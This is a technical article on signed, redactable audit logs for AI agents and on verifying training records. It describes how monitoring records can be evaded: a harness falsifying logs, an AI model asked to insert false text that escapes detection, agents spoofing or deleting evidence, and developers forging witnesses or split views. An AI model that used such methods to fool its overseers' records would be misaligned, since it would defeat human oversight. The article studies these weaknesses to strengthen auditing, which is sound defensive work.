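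Oswal therefore sorts fields into three tiers. Fields leave the customer's system unchanged if rules may need them and they don't identify anyone. Fields that are useful but identifying leave only in a reduced form, such as the domain of an email address. Other fields don't leave at all. Of the 19 fields in Oswal's reference set, 11 are in the first tier, 6 in the second and 2 in the third, so the raw values of 8 fields stay with the customer. These figures are for Oswal's own rules, and other companies' rules might divide the fields quite differently. The system runs only in a few private pilots.

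A signer using Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme could likewise make the domain and the full address separate elements. But very small elements make it easier to mislead readers. Even if the elements are numbered, a hurried reader may overlook the gap left by a deleted "not". A test score means little without the pass mark, so the two should be in the same element. More elements also mean more work. If each of 1,000 entries has a stub and four fields, the log has 5,001 elements and needs a 720-kilobyte key. For an almost complete release, multiplying out the polynomial by the simplest method would take about 12.5 million multiplications, compared with half a million for 1,000 undivided entries.

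### What to put in a stub

A stub with only a number proves that an entry existed. Adding the time and type lets the auditor judge which removals matter. Including the outcome of an action is especially useful, because the developer can then withhold the details of a failed test but cannot hide the failure. *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif's draft standard for logging AI agents, requires the outcome, along with the agent's identity, the kind of action and a trust level.

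A stub should also record whether the entry has a body. Shaw's system uses "gap markers" for actions that went ahead without a recorded decision. In a redactable log, a similar marker would let auditors distinguish content that was never recorded from content the developer withheld.

Every recipient can see whatever detail a stub includes, so the stub itself can reveal part of what the developer meant to remove. Oswal reports that a function meant to remove identifying numbers from file paths left "patient-record-778812" untouched because it matched only parts of the path that were all digits or in another standard identifier format. An automated test revealed the mistake by searching the entire output for the identifier. Oswal concluded that discarding a whole component is safer than trying to clean it, and changed the function to drop the last part of every path. As a result, rules can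 no longer refer to filenames. The equivalent for stubs would be to choose from a fixed list of event types and leave out free text.

### Recording each removal

A stub can't include the reason for a removal, because the signer writes the stub before anyone decides what to remove. The developer can give the reason in a later entry.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks who is behind an AI agent's request and whether that person may make it. The gateway records each decision as a numbered row in a hash chain and stores the sensitive content encrypted. After a set period, it erases the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds a new entry about the redaction. It never deletes the row. The chain still verifies because the row's hash covers the decision and a hash of the content, both of which remain in the log.

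In Kodathala's measurements, the gateway added at most 0.03 milliseconds to each decision. All 58 of its automated tests passed, including tests of edits, deletions and erasure. Kodathala doesn't report how long erasure takes on a large log. Erasure also serves a different purpose from a redacted release. Nobody can recover content that aiAuthZ has erased, but a developer that withholds a body from one auditor can still show it to another.

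*MemLineage* (2026), which describes a protected memory for AI agents, also logs deletions as events. The system adds a "tombstone" that identifies the deleted entry and gives the reason, while the original record stays in the log. Emirdag's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (2026) proposes a standard that includes a "redaction receipt" and requires the sequence of records to be complete.

A developer using Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme could do the same in its next signed log. An entry might state that on 2 April the developer withheld body 3 of the 31 March log from a particular auditor because of customer data, and body 5 because of legal advice. If the developer later gave another auditor a different reason, the two auditors could compare the explanations.

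### A hash of the body in the stub

Some systems remove sensitive content before they write the log entry. Oswal objects that the log then commits the company to an edited version of events, and an auditor cannot tell what was removed. In Oswal's design, the customer's software first computes a hash of all the details of an action, then removes or reduces fields. The log contains the hash of the full version and a definition showing which fields existed and which left the customer's system. The company can later change its choice of fields without affecting old entries. An auditor who obtains the full details can hash them and compare the result with the log. But the design relies on the customer's software to hash the true details, because the logging system never receives them in full.

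The hash has no random component, so anyone with access to the log can test guesses about the removed content. A salt, a random string like the one in a simple hash commitment, prevents this. The signer stores the salt in the body and puts H(salt ‖ content) in the stub. When the developer removes the body, the salt is removed too.

A salted hash makes it easier to disclose a body later. The developer can send the body of entry 3 to the auditor, who hashes it and compares the result with stub 3. Without the hash, the developer would have to compute a new witness for the larger release. The hash also prevents a signer from preparing two bodies for the same entry and choosing between them later, because only one will match. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, plans to use hash commitments for sensitive values in a log of AI agents' actions, but the system is unfinished and has no measurements yet.

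The Agent Flight Recorder uses a different method to disclose content one event at a time. It encrypts each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 receives three keys. After decrypting an event, the auditor checks it against the hash in the event's record. The software derives the keys for each batch of events from a single batch key. This saves storage, but anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a court order, can decrypt the whole batch.

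Putting hashes in the stubs weakens the privacy guarantee of Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme. Their theorem covers only the signature, but the hash is part of a disclosed element. The privacy of the body therefore depends on the hash function and the salt, and no longer holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Hashed stubs also weaken the case for the constant-size signature, since an ordinary signature on the header and stubs would serve much of the same purpose.

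### Batches for a growing log

A commitment covers a fixed set, but a log keeps growing, so the developer can sign a new batch each day with its own header, stubs and bodies. The header gives the batch number, the date, the number of entries and the previous day's commitment C. Including C links the batches, because each commitment fixes the contents of its batch, including the previous commitment. C reveals nothing about the earlier entries because it is perfectly hiding.

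Batches also keep the commitment key small. At 10,000 entries a day, a daily batch with stubs and bodies needs a key of about 2.9 megabytes, while one commitment for the whole year would need about 1.05 gigabytes. But daily batches require a separate signature for each day, which adds up to about 175 kilobytes a year.

The last batches can still go missing without leaving a gap, just as the last entries of a log can. Signing one batch every day solves this, because an auditor who asks for March then expects 31 batches, even if the agent did nothing on some days. The signer can sign a batch for an empty day because the header is an element of the set, and Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme only requires that the set not be empty.

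Until the developer signs a batch, nothing protects its entries. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), which analyses a similar log for AI agents, states that the guarantee does not cover cutting off entries added after the most recent checkpoint. With daily batches, the developer has up to 24 hours to delete an embarrassing entry before signing the total.

The Agent Flight Recorder combines the hashes of each batch into one hash, links it to the previous batch, and publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain. To find the cost of shorter batches, Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing fees on a test network and converted them into dollars at assumed prices for a low-cost blockchain.

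| Events per batch | Length of batch at one event per second | Cost per 100,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

On Ethereum's main network, batches of 100 would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events. In tests on mostly simulated agent activity, the full system recorded an event in a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The event that completed each batch took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the software also had to prepare the publication.

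Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, in both cases missing the change to the final event. Adding a hash for each batch of 100 events caught all of them. They also created second versions of the log that split off from the original at ten different points. Each version was internally consistent, so neither the chain nor the batch hashes revealed the split. The verifier detected it only by comparing the second version with the hashes that the original recorder had published.

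## What a developer who holds the signing key could still fake

Numbers, totals and stubs help an auditor only if the signer used them honestly. Tezuka and Tanaka's unforgeability theorem doesn't guarantee that, because it covers only attackers without the signing key. The theorem suits their example of a government archive, where nobody suspects the government of falsifying its own records. It rules out forgery by a citizen who might alter the redacted copy before showing it to someone else.

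In an AI audit, the auditor has to consider that the developer might cheat. The developer signs the log, redacts it and, in Tezuka and Tanaka's algorithms, also generates the commitment key. The scheme alone doesn't stop the developer from signing a cleaner log later, making false witnesses, signing two versions of the same entry, or showing different logs to different people. Any of these could mislead an auditor even though the signature is valid.

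### Signing a cleaner log later

In the six-entry log, entry 4 records that a test failed. In June, the developer could change "failed" to "passed", commit to the altered log, date the header 31 March and sign. The new signature would be as valid as the original, because the date in the header is only text.

An outside anchor, which is a dated copy of the commitment C held by someone the developer does not control, can reveal that the log was altered. On 31 March the developer sends the auditor C and its signature σ_C, which together take 432 bytes. In June the auditor accepts a release only if it contains the same C, which the altered log cannot match. Because C reveals nothing about the entries, the developer can send it before deciding what to redact or who will see the log.

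This arrangement needs an auditor already in place in March. If an investigator arrives in September after an incident, someone else must have kept the record. Timestamping services exist for this purpose. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, a client sends the service a hash and gets back a signed token containing the hash and the time. Anyone can later check the token with the service's public key.

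Mandato, Racioppi's unfinished system for controlling and logging AI agents' actions, relies on such tokens. It is designed to combine the hashes of a batch of records into one hash, seal that hash and obtain a timestamp for it. Racioppi wants to use "qualified" services later, which European Union law recognises under the eIDAS regulation. The timestamped batches would then carry a legal presumption of integrity, so anyone disputing them would have to show that something was wrong.

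A timestamp shows only that the commitment existed by a certain time. Racioppi acknowledges that the operator could suppress records before the commitment is timestamped, and suggests shorter intervals between timestamps or a second party who also signs. How often to timestamp when the operator may be hostile is still an open question in the design.

Even an honest developer has a reason to send the commitment elsewhere promptly, because until then an agent that can reach the log can change it without leaving a trace. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes keeping evidence of AI agents' actions outside the systems the agents run on, partly because investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in transcripts.

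### False witnesses

An anchor fixes C, but a developer who knows the trapdoor *a* can make the same C support entries that were never in the log. To pass verification, W multiplied by f_T(a) must give C, where T is the set of disclosed entries. Someone who knows *a* can calculate f_T(a) as an ordinary number and divide by it, which gives a witness for any T they like:

W = C / f_T(a)

In the toy log, a = 7 and the commitment to {2, 3, 5} is C = 19. Suppose the developer wants to fake a proof that 11 was in the log. Then f_T(7) = 7 − 11 = −4, and dividing 19 by −4 modulo 101 gives W = 71. The verifier multiplies 71 by −4 to get −284, which equals 19 modulo 101, and accepts the entry. The developer doesn't need the random number r or a new signature.

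This follows directly from the algorithms in Tezuka and Tanaka's paper and in Fuchsbauer and colleagues' paper, though neither presents it as an attack. Both papers include the formula for the exceptional case where a log entry equals *a*. An auditor cannot recognise a false witness by examining it, because only one group element passes the check for a given commitment and set of entries, and the formula produces that element whether or not the entries are genuine.

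The developer could also defeat the test for an unredacted log, in which the auditor asks for r instead of a witness. In the toy example, a developer who knows *a* can calculate that r = 74 opens C = 19 to {1, 4}, and present that set as the complete log. The developer could instead submit the special opening that Fuchsbauer and colleagues provide for the exceptional case. This opening consists of *a* and the bit 1, and their algorithm accepts it for any set. Submitting it would reveal the trapdoor, though, and an auditor's software should reject it anyway.

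The trapdoor does no such harm in the credential system for which Fuchsbauer and colleagues designed the commitment. The organisation that issues credentials to users keeps *a* as part of its secret key, but false witnesses would gain it little because it can already issue a credential with any contents. In Tezuka and Tanaka's version, the signing key does not include *a*, so an honest signer can discard *a* after making the commitment key. However, an auditor cannot verify that the signer has done so.

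### Making the commitment key in public

The remedy is for many people to make the commitment key together, so that none of them learns *a*. *Lite-PoT* (2025) describes the usual procedure, a powers-of-tau ceremony, named after the Greek letter often used for the trapdoor. One participant publishes a key. The next picks a secret number *b* and multiplies the first element of the key by *b*, the second by *b*², the third by *b*³ and so on, which gives a key with the trapdoor *ab*.

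The toy key consists of 7, 49 and 40, the first three powers of 7 modulo 101. If the next participant picks b = 5, they multiply these by 5, 25 and 125 modulo 101 and get 35, 13 and 51, the first three powers of 35. In the real scheme, the key's elements hide the numbers they contain, so this participant never sees the 7. Everyone deletes their own secret afterwards. Recovering the trapdoor would require all the participants to pool their secrets, so one honest participant is enough to prevent it. An auditor who takes part and deletes their own secret therefore doesn't need to trust anyone else to have deleted theirs.

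*Lite-PoT* also lists what can go wrong. A participant might replace the key with one whose trapdoor they know, or block others from contributing. The participants must agree on the final key, and outsiders need access to its history. Pairings help with part of this. If

e([aⁱ⁺¹]₁, [1]₂) = e([aⁱ]₁, [a]₂)

holds for every i, the first-group elements are successive powers of one number. To rule out replacement, each participant must also prove that they built on the previous key.

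A developer could reuse the result of an existing ceremony. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) describes a plan to do this for a system that certifies that a person wrote a text. In its worst case, all the participants collude and could forge proofs, but they could not uncover what genuine proofs hide. The same is true of Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme.

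An existing key also has to be long enough in both groups. The signer needs one power in the first group for each element of the log, and the verifier needs one in the second group for each disclosed element. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) reports that the Ethereum blockchain's ceremony drew 141,416 contributions over 208 days in 2023, so collusion by all the contributors is very unlikely. But according to Ethereum's *kzg ceremony specs*, the first of the four keys it produced goes up to power 4,095 in the first group and only 64 in the second. An auditor could use that key to check the eleven disclosed elements of the six-entry log, but it is too short for a log of 1,000 entries, where the header and stubs alone come to 1,001 elements.

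Fuchsbauer and colleagues suggest placing the witness in the second group to speed up verification. This would also ease the limit, because the second group would then need only one power for each *removed* element. By this reasoning, the same Ethereum key could work for logs of up to 4,095 elements, or 2,047 entries with a stub and a body each, plus a header, provided that the developer removed no more than 64 elements. This version has no known implementation, but it would suit audit logs from which little is missing.

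Longer keys exist. *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, a ceremony open to new participants since 2019, produces more than 530 million powers, but it uses BN254, an older set of pairing groups with a smaller security margin than BLS12-381. *Perpetual Powers of Tau (for BLS381)*, by the GitHub user jnthnvctr, describes a BLS12-381 version for the Filecoin network with more than 260 million powers. Both totals refer to the first group, and PSE's *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, an account by an Ethereum research group, explains that the list for the second group can have a different length. Ceremony software usually makes the second list about half as long, which would be ample for the 20,001 elements of a daily batch of 10,000 entries. A developer should still check the second list's length in the actual file.

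Using only the beginning of a long public key saves storage, but an attacker can still use every published power. The scheme's assumptions therefore have to hold for the full length of the key, even if the developer's logs are short.

Tezuka and Tanaka's scheme needs only a small change. Fuchsbauer and colleagues put the commitment key in the public parameters, and Tezuka and Tanaka moved it into key generation for convenience. Their theorems still hold if the key is moved back, because an honest party generates it in the security definition either way. Binding and subset-soundness then restrict the developer too, since both definitions let the attacker choose the commitment.

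### Two bodies for one entry

Even with a ceremony key, the developer decides what goes into the set. Suppose that in the toy log {2, 3, 5}, 2 stands for the stub of entry 4, 3 for the body "failed" and 5 for the body "passed". The developer has then signed both results under the same entry number.

For a regulator, it removes 5 and computes the witness 3 × (7 − 5) = 6. For a customer, it removes 3 and computes the witness 3 × (7 − 3) = 12. Both releases pass the signature check with C = 19:

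| Recipient | Entries disclosed | Result shown | W | Check (modulo 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 2 and 3 | "failed" | 6 | 6 × 5 × 4 = 19 |
| Customer | 2 and 5 | "passed" | 12 | 12 × 5 × 2 = 19 |

The developer used the redaction algorithm as published and did not need the trapdoor. An anchor would not help, because both releases contain the same commitment. Each release also satisfies the rule that an entry number may have at most one body.

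This problem follows from the published algorithms, though Tezuka and Tanaka don't discuss it. They write that numbering the elements turns their scheme for sets into a scheme for lists. That is true if the signer numbers them honestly, but nothing stops a set from containing several elements that begin with "4", even though a list can have only one fourth entry.

The same trick works for stubs and headers. A developer could sign one header with a total of six and another with a total of five, then disclose whichever matches the entries it wants to show. It could also put two complete logs into one set, one with the failed test and one without. The salted hashes described earlier tie each stub to a single body, but they don't stop the signer from preparing a second stub with a different hash.

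A short commitment key gives little protection either. If the key has room for exactly 13 elements, the developer can fit a second body by leaving out an element it never intends to disclose.

If the regulator and the customer compare their releases, they will find the contradiction. The two releases also prove the misconduct to others, since both verify against the same signed commitment and nobody knows the trapdoor. An auditor who works alone needs some other protection.

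One option is a vector commitment, which allows only one value in each position. Fuchsbauer and colleagues describe two ways to commit to data with a polynomial. Their own scheme makes the entries the roots of the polynomial, the points where it equals zero, and a polynomial can have many roots. The alternative is to make entry 4 the value of the polynomial at X = 4. Since a polynomial has only one value at each point, entry 4 cannot be both "failed" and "passed". The 2015 scheme by Camenisch and colleagues uses a signed vector commitment, so it would prevent this kind of cheating, provided the commitment key is trustworthy.

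A developer that wants to keep the set commitment could sign a hash of the header and all the stubs together with C. The auditor always receives the header and stubs and can recompute the hash, so the signer cannot prepare alternative versions of them that fit the same signature. If each stub contains a salted hash of its entry's body, the auditor can also accept only one body for each entry, but the set commitment then adds little.

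The third solution is for someone trustworthy to check the whole log once. An evaluator on the developer's premises could run the test for an unredacted log and confirm that there is one header and that each entry has one stub and at most one body. The test is reliable if the commitment key came from a ceremony. The evaluator then signs C, and later auditors can accept any release that carries this second signature. These auditors must trust the evaluator, who needs access to everything the developer wants to hide, or at least to software that can check it.

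### Different logs for different people

A developer could also sign and anchor two separate logs on the same day and give one to a regulator and the other to its customers, which is called a split view. Each log can have one header, one body per entry and a genuine timestamp from 31 March. The timestamping service receives only hashes and need not publish what it has stamped, so neither group learns that the other log exists. The developer could also prepare several versions in March and decide in June which one to use.

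A transparency log, a public list to which its operator can only add, makes it easier to discover the second version. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from Certificate Transparency, a project that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar. DigiNotar issued website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right site. Public logs of these certificates let a site's owner look for any that the owner never requested. The logs do not stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, but they make it possible to discover it and hold the issuer responsible.

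Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that publishers of open AI models record their signatures in Rekor, the transparency log of the open-source project Sigstore. Users could then be sure they had downloaded the same version of a model as everyone else. In tests on nine large models, signing and recording added 478 to 602 milliseconds to the time needed to hash the files. Verification added about 6 milliseconds and worked offline.

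A developer could record log commitments in Rekor in the same way. But an offline check shows only that a particular commitment is there. Someone has to search Rekor to find a second commitment for the same day, and perfect hiding makes this harder because commitments to rival versions of the March log look like unrelated random strings. The developer should therefore sign each commitment together with a readable label giving the log's name and batch number. Two different commitments with the same label would then give anyone clear evidence of a split view.

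Auditors would also have to reject any release whose commitment is missing from the public log, because voluntary signing is rare. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that publishers have used Hugging Face's signing option for fewer than 2% of the models there.

The operator of a transparency log could itself show different lists to different people. Countersigners guard against this by signing a new state of the list only after checking that it extends the last state they signed. If auditors require signatures from several independent countersigners, the operator can maintain two lists only with the countersigners' help.

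An outside body could also take part in signing the AI log. To protect against the theft of a single key, Brömme suggests threshold signatures, which divide a signing key among several parties so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. They could also restrain the developer. If every signature required the outside body's share, the developer could not sign a replacement or a second version alone. Tezuka and Tanaka's theorems allow this if the threshold scheme is secure and can sign C. The benefit depends on how independent the outside body is.

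Brömme proposes publishing commitments on a blockchain, whose records many computers maintain jointly. The anchor time is when the blockchain has irreversibly included the commitment. Brömme stresses that this is the latest time the record could have been created, not the time of the event it describes. Network delays and fees can also change the order in which commitments appear, so the log needs its own numbers to show the sequence of events. Brömme describes an architecture but reports no tests.

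The main types of anchor differ in whom the auditor has to trust and in how a second version would come to light.

| Anchor | What the auditor has to trust | How a second version would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Copy sent to the auditor | The auditor's own records | Recipients compare their copies |
| Timestamping service | The service's clock, its key and its refusal to backdate | The service usually offers no way to find it |
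| Transparency log | The operator, or enough independent countersigners | Someone searches for two commitments with the same label |
| Public blockchain | The network's resistance to rewriting its history | Someone searches the developer's known account |

On a blockchain, the developer could publish the rival commitment from an account that nobody knows it controls. Auditors therefore need to know the official account in advance and ignore all others. Brömme similarly asks that every anchor be traceable to an authorised component of the evidence system.

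Where a single regulator oversees a developer, the simplest anchor may be the best. The regulator could keep a list of daily signed commitments, which would take up about 158 kilobytes a year, and publish it so that customers and later investigators can compare their releases with it. A log that the developer runs itself would not give the same assurance because, as Brömme notes, even an append-only log requires trust in its operator if it sits in the operator's own domain.

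Brömme warns that even with an independent anchor, a compromised logging system could suppress the real communication and anchor a harmless substitute. The substitute would have a valid signature, a public commitment and an accurate date.

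## Whether the signed log matches what the model was trained on and did

An anchored signature fixes a log's contents as of a certain date, but the log may already be false or incomplete by then. Suppose the agent in the six-entry log also emailed a file to an outsider at 09:15, and the developer's software never logged it. The signature, the numbering and the anchor would still pass an auditor's checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of their Agent Flight Recorder, and no signature scheme can ensure that a log is complete.

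Omissions from audit logs and training logs need different remedies. Evidence of an email that was never logged has to come from someone else's records, but unlogged training data changes the finished model, so an auditor can look for a mismatch between the log and the model.

### Actions that never reach the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines claims such as "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check such a claim, the developer has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

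Zhao and colleagues prove that a developer's own log can never justify the verdict "supported". Their proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, both with approval, and the log lists both. In the second, the agent also sends email c without approval, and the developer's software leaves it out of the log. The log, its signature, its hash chain and any dated copy of its commitment that an outsider holds are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only these records has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if c was sent, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it wasn't, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". To support the claim that no unapproved email was sent, the auditor needs independent records in which any such email would have appeared.

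Refuting a claim takes much less evidence than proving one. A signed entry showing that a test failed disproves the claim that every test passed, even if other entries are missing from the log. Zhao and colleagues add that when the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval, the auditor also needs a complete list of approvals for the period, written by a system that neither the agent nor the team running it controls.

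This asymmetry makes a redactable signature better evidence against a developer than for one. A regulator or employee with the full log and its original signature could, without the signing key, remove everything except the header, the stubs and the body of entry 4. The remainder would still prove that the developer had signed a record of a failed test. A developer that releases 999 entries showing no problems proves much less about its conduct.

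Zhao and colleagues illustrate the argument with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The signature on the agent's log verifies, and the log lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't yet say whether the agent broke the rules, but knows that the gateway's record of which program sent the email would help.

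An auditor could make the same comparison with a redacted log. If each stub gives the time and type of an action, the auditor would see three email stubs but four deliveries, even if the developer had removed every body. The auditor needs more detail to check the approvals, because the policy in this example ties each one to a recipient and a hash of the attachment. If the developer has removed those fields, the auditor can't tell whether an approval covers the email. A developer that expects to make claims about approvals should therefore put these fields in elements it can disclose.

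Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. Zhao and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. They recommend that guidance require a named second writer, such as a gateway, for every kind of consequential action.

### An experiment with 28 false logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what a second log writer adds. A harness is the program that passes messages between an AI model and its tools, and it usually also writes the log. They made the harness of aider, a coding assistant, falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness also kept a hash chain over its own log.

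The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. When Dai and colleagues compared the logs with a record kept outside the harness, they found all 14 omissions and all 14 additions.

The hash chain could not detect them because the logs were false from the start. Tezuka and Tanaka's signature would have verified on the same logs for the same reason.

The outside record logs actions that a harness can't avoid. One part logs every request to the model and every reply, and the other logs every program that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares this record with the harness's own log. An item that appears only in the outside record was omitted from the harness's log, and an item that appears only in the harness's log was added or altered. Each log format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines of code to split the log into items, plus a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately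 writes itself.

The 28 false logs were an easy test because Dai and colleagues knew what they had falsified. They then tested the method on logs that were new to the checking software.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 28 false logs from aider | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| New logs in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 after adding exemptions |
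| New logs from three harnesses, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The last row is the best evidence, because nobody could adjust the rules to fit the logs. Dai and colleagues also gave the rules to an AI model and asked it to add false text that would escape detection. The model failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the log. After a one-line change that let each genuine item count only once, the model failed in all 50 attempts in a second round.

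Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, unmodified SWE-agent dropped tool calls from its logs in 19 of 28 runs. The logs looked orderly, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had the outside record.

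Reading a log carefully is a much less reliable way to detect changes than comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues made one small change in each of 115 logs and asked AI models whether anyone had altered them. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

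### When the developer runs both logs

Dai and colleagues assume the computer's operator is honest, since a dishonest operator could rewrite the outside record too. To check the operator for the runs in the last row of the table, they compared the outside record with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls. The copies matched the record byte for byte.

This check is not available when an AI developer runs its own agent on its own model, because the operator and the model provider are the same company. The second record then has to come from an outside body or from whoever was affected by the agent's actions. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for instance, any server logs Hugging Face kept would have been beyond OpenAI's control.

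The second record also has to cover more than the conversation with the model. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failing test output to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the outside record of messages also contained the false result. But the record of programs included the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded. The exit code exposed the false output in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

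None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework's own software. A developer would therefore have to add such a record before offering a signed audit log as evidence that the log is complete.

### Why a training log is easier to test

A training step is a calculation. It takes the model's parameters θ, a set of running values s that the training program uses to adjust its updates (the optimiser state), and a batch of data d. It produces new parameters and a new state:

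(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

An auditor could start from the same initial model, repeat every training step with the batches in the log, and compare the result with the finished model. A match would be strong evidence that the log was accurate and complete, because an extra batch would almost certainly have changed the parameters. The developer could still hide data in the initial model or in the training program, so the auditor would have to inspect both. This test takes as much computation as the original training, and the auditor needs all the data.

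*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to avoid these costs. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves the model's state at intervals and a verifier reruns some of the steps. Saving and moving so much data is impractical for large models. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a statistical method that relies on language models briefly memorising data they have just seen. It can show that the listed data had an effect, but it doesn't reliably detect extra data that the trainer left off the list. Other researchers developed cryptographic proofs of every training step. One such system took just under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters, which Liu and Sharma consider too slow for practical use.

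### Replaying a random sample of steps

Liu and Sharma's own system makes random checks while training is under way. For each step, it does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the parameters, the optimiser state and the batch.
2. It lets the training step run and records fingerprints of the new parameters and state.
3. It computes a random number from a hash of these fingerprints and uses it to decide whether to check the step.
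4. If it selects the step, it repeats the calculation with the declared program and data, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one in a hash chain.

Because the fingerprints come before the random choice of steps to check, a trainer can't wait to see which steps will go unchecked and cheat only on those. The trainer also can't keep restarting in secret until it gets a lucky run, because the verifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned one as a failure.

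Hashing every parameter at every step would slow training, so the system multiplies each matrix of parameters by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the smaller product. If the random matrix has *l* columns, a change to one row of the parameters can leave the product the same only if it alters at least *l* + 1 numbers. Liu and Sharma tried to design such changes for a model with 100 million parameters, and found that any change large enough to noticeably affect the model's output also changed the hash.

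They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters and checked 1% of the steps. For the largest model, trained across two GPUs, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The verifier reads the finished chain once, needs little memory, and repeats no training. The tested models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, for which the added time and memory are unknown.

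### What a 1% check can detect

If a trainer secretly uses different data in one step, there is a 99% chance that the system doesn't check that step. For *k* such steps, the chance that it checks none of them is 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% for 100 steps and falls below 1% at 459. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the detection rates closely matched the theory, and the system almost always caught attacks that used enough data to poison a model.

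The figure of 99% per step depends on the different data also changing the optimiser state, which the replay compares in full. The proven guarantee is much weaker if someone edits only the parameters and preserves their fingerprint. The replay then compares one randomly chosen parameter, so an edit to a few thousand parameters among two billion would almost certainly go undetected, even in a step the system checks.

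A random check is therefore likely to detect a large undeclared dataset but can easily miss a single document. For example, a customer may want proof that the developer never trained on their medical file, which might have appeared in only one step. To have a 99% chance of catching it, the system would have to repeat 99% of the steps, roughly doubling the computation needed for training.

### Proving that data was not used

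Liu and Sharma also let the verifier search for particular texts. Each batch's record contains a fingerprint for every run of *L* consecutive tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). To check whether a passage was in the training data, the verifier computes the passage's fingerprints and looks for them in the chain. If they are absent and the chain is complete, the trainer did not use the passage in that form.

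The qualification "in that form" matters because the fingerprints match only exact text. A trainer could avoid a match by changing at least one token in every run of *L*. A model trained on a safety test paraphrased this way would pass the search, even though it had in effect seen the questions.

How much an auditor can check depends on what the developer discloses. If both the training data and the finished model are open, the auditor can check which data the trainer used and which it left out. If only the finished model is open, the auditor can still check that a known set of test questions was not in the training data. If the public can use the model only through an online service, Liu and Sharma list nothing that the system can certify, since an outsider has no parameters to compare with the chain. An evaluator working on the developer's premises could make that comparison.

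### Who carries out the check

The replay runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate the program that signs the records. The security proof assumes that this program supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. The tested version instead uses obfuscation, which is weaker but faster and means scrambling the program's code so that people can't easily understand or modify it.

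Trainers who broke the obfuscation could sign whatever they liked. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent and asked it to produce a false but valid record, which it had not managed after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional security audit, and a large AI developer could devote far more effort to an attack.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It uses LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones, so there is much less calculation to prove.

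Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset, a hash of the starting model and a description of the training program. For each step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the declared program. The software combines these proofs into one for the whole run. The combined proof covers every step, unlike a 1% check, so a single undeclared batch would make it fail.

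On a server with several GPUs, proving one step took 16.8 seconds for a small LoRA configuration and 31.2 seconds for one with twice as many new parameters. Akgül and colleagues' English dataset has 200,000 examples, or 3,125 batches of 64. Proving these one after another at 16.8 seconds each would take about 15 hours. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can verify it in under 0.2 seconds. The proofs require rounded arithmetic, which made the models 2% to 3% worse at predicting text by the standard measure. Akgül and colleagues don't name the model or give its size, so it is hard to tell how much computation the method would need for a larger one.

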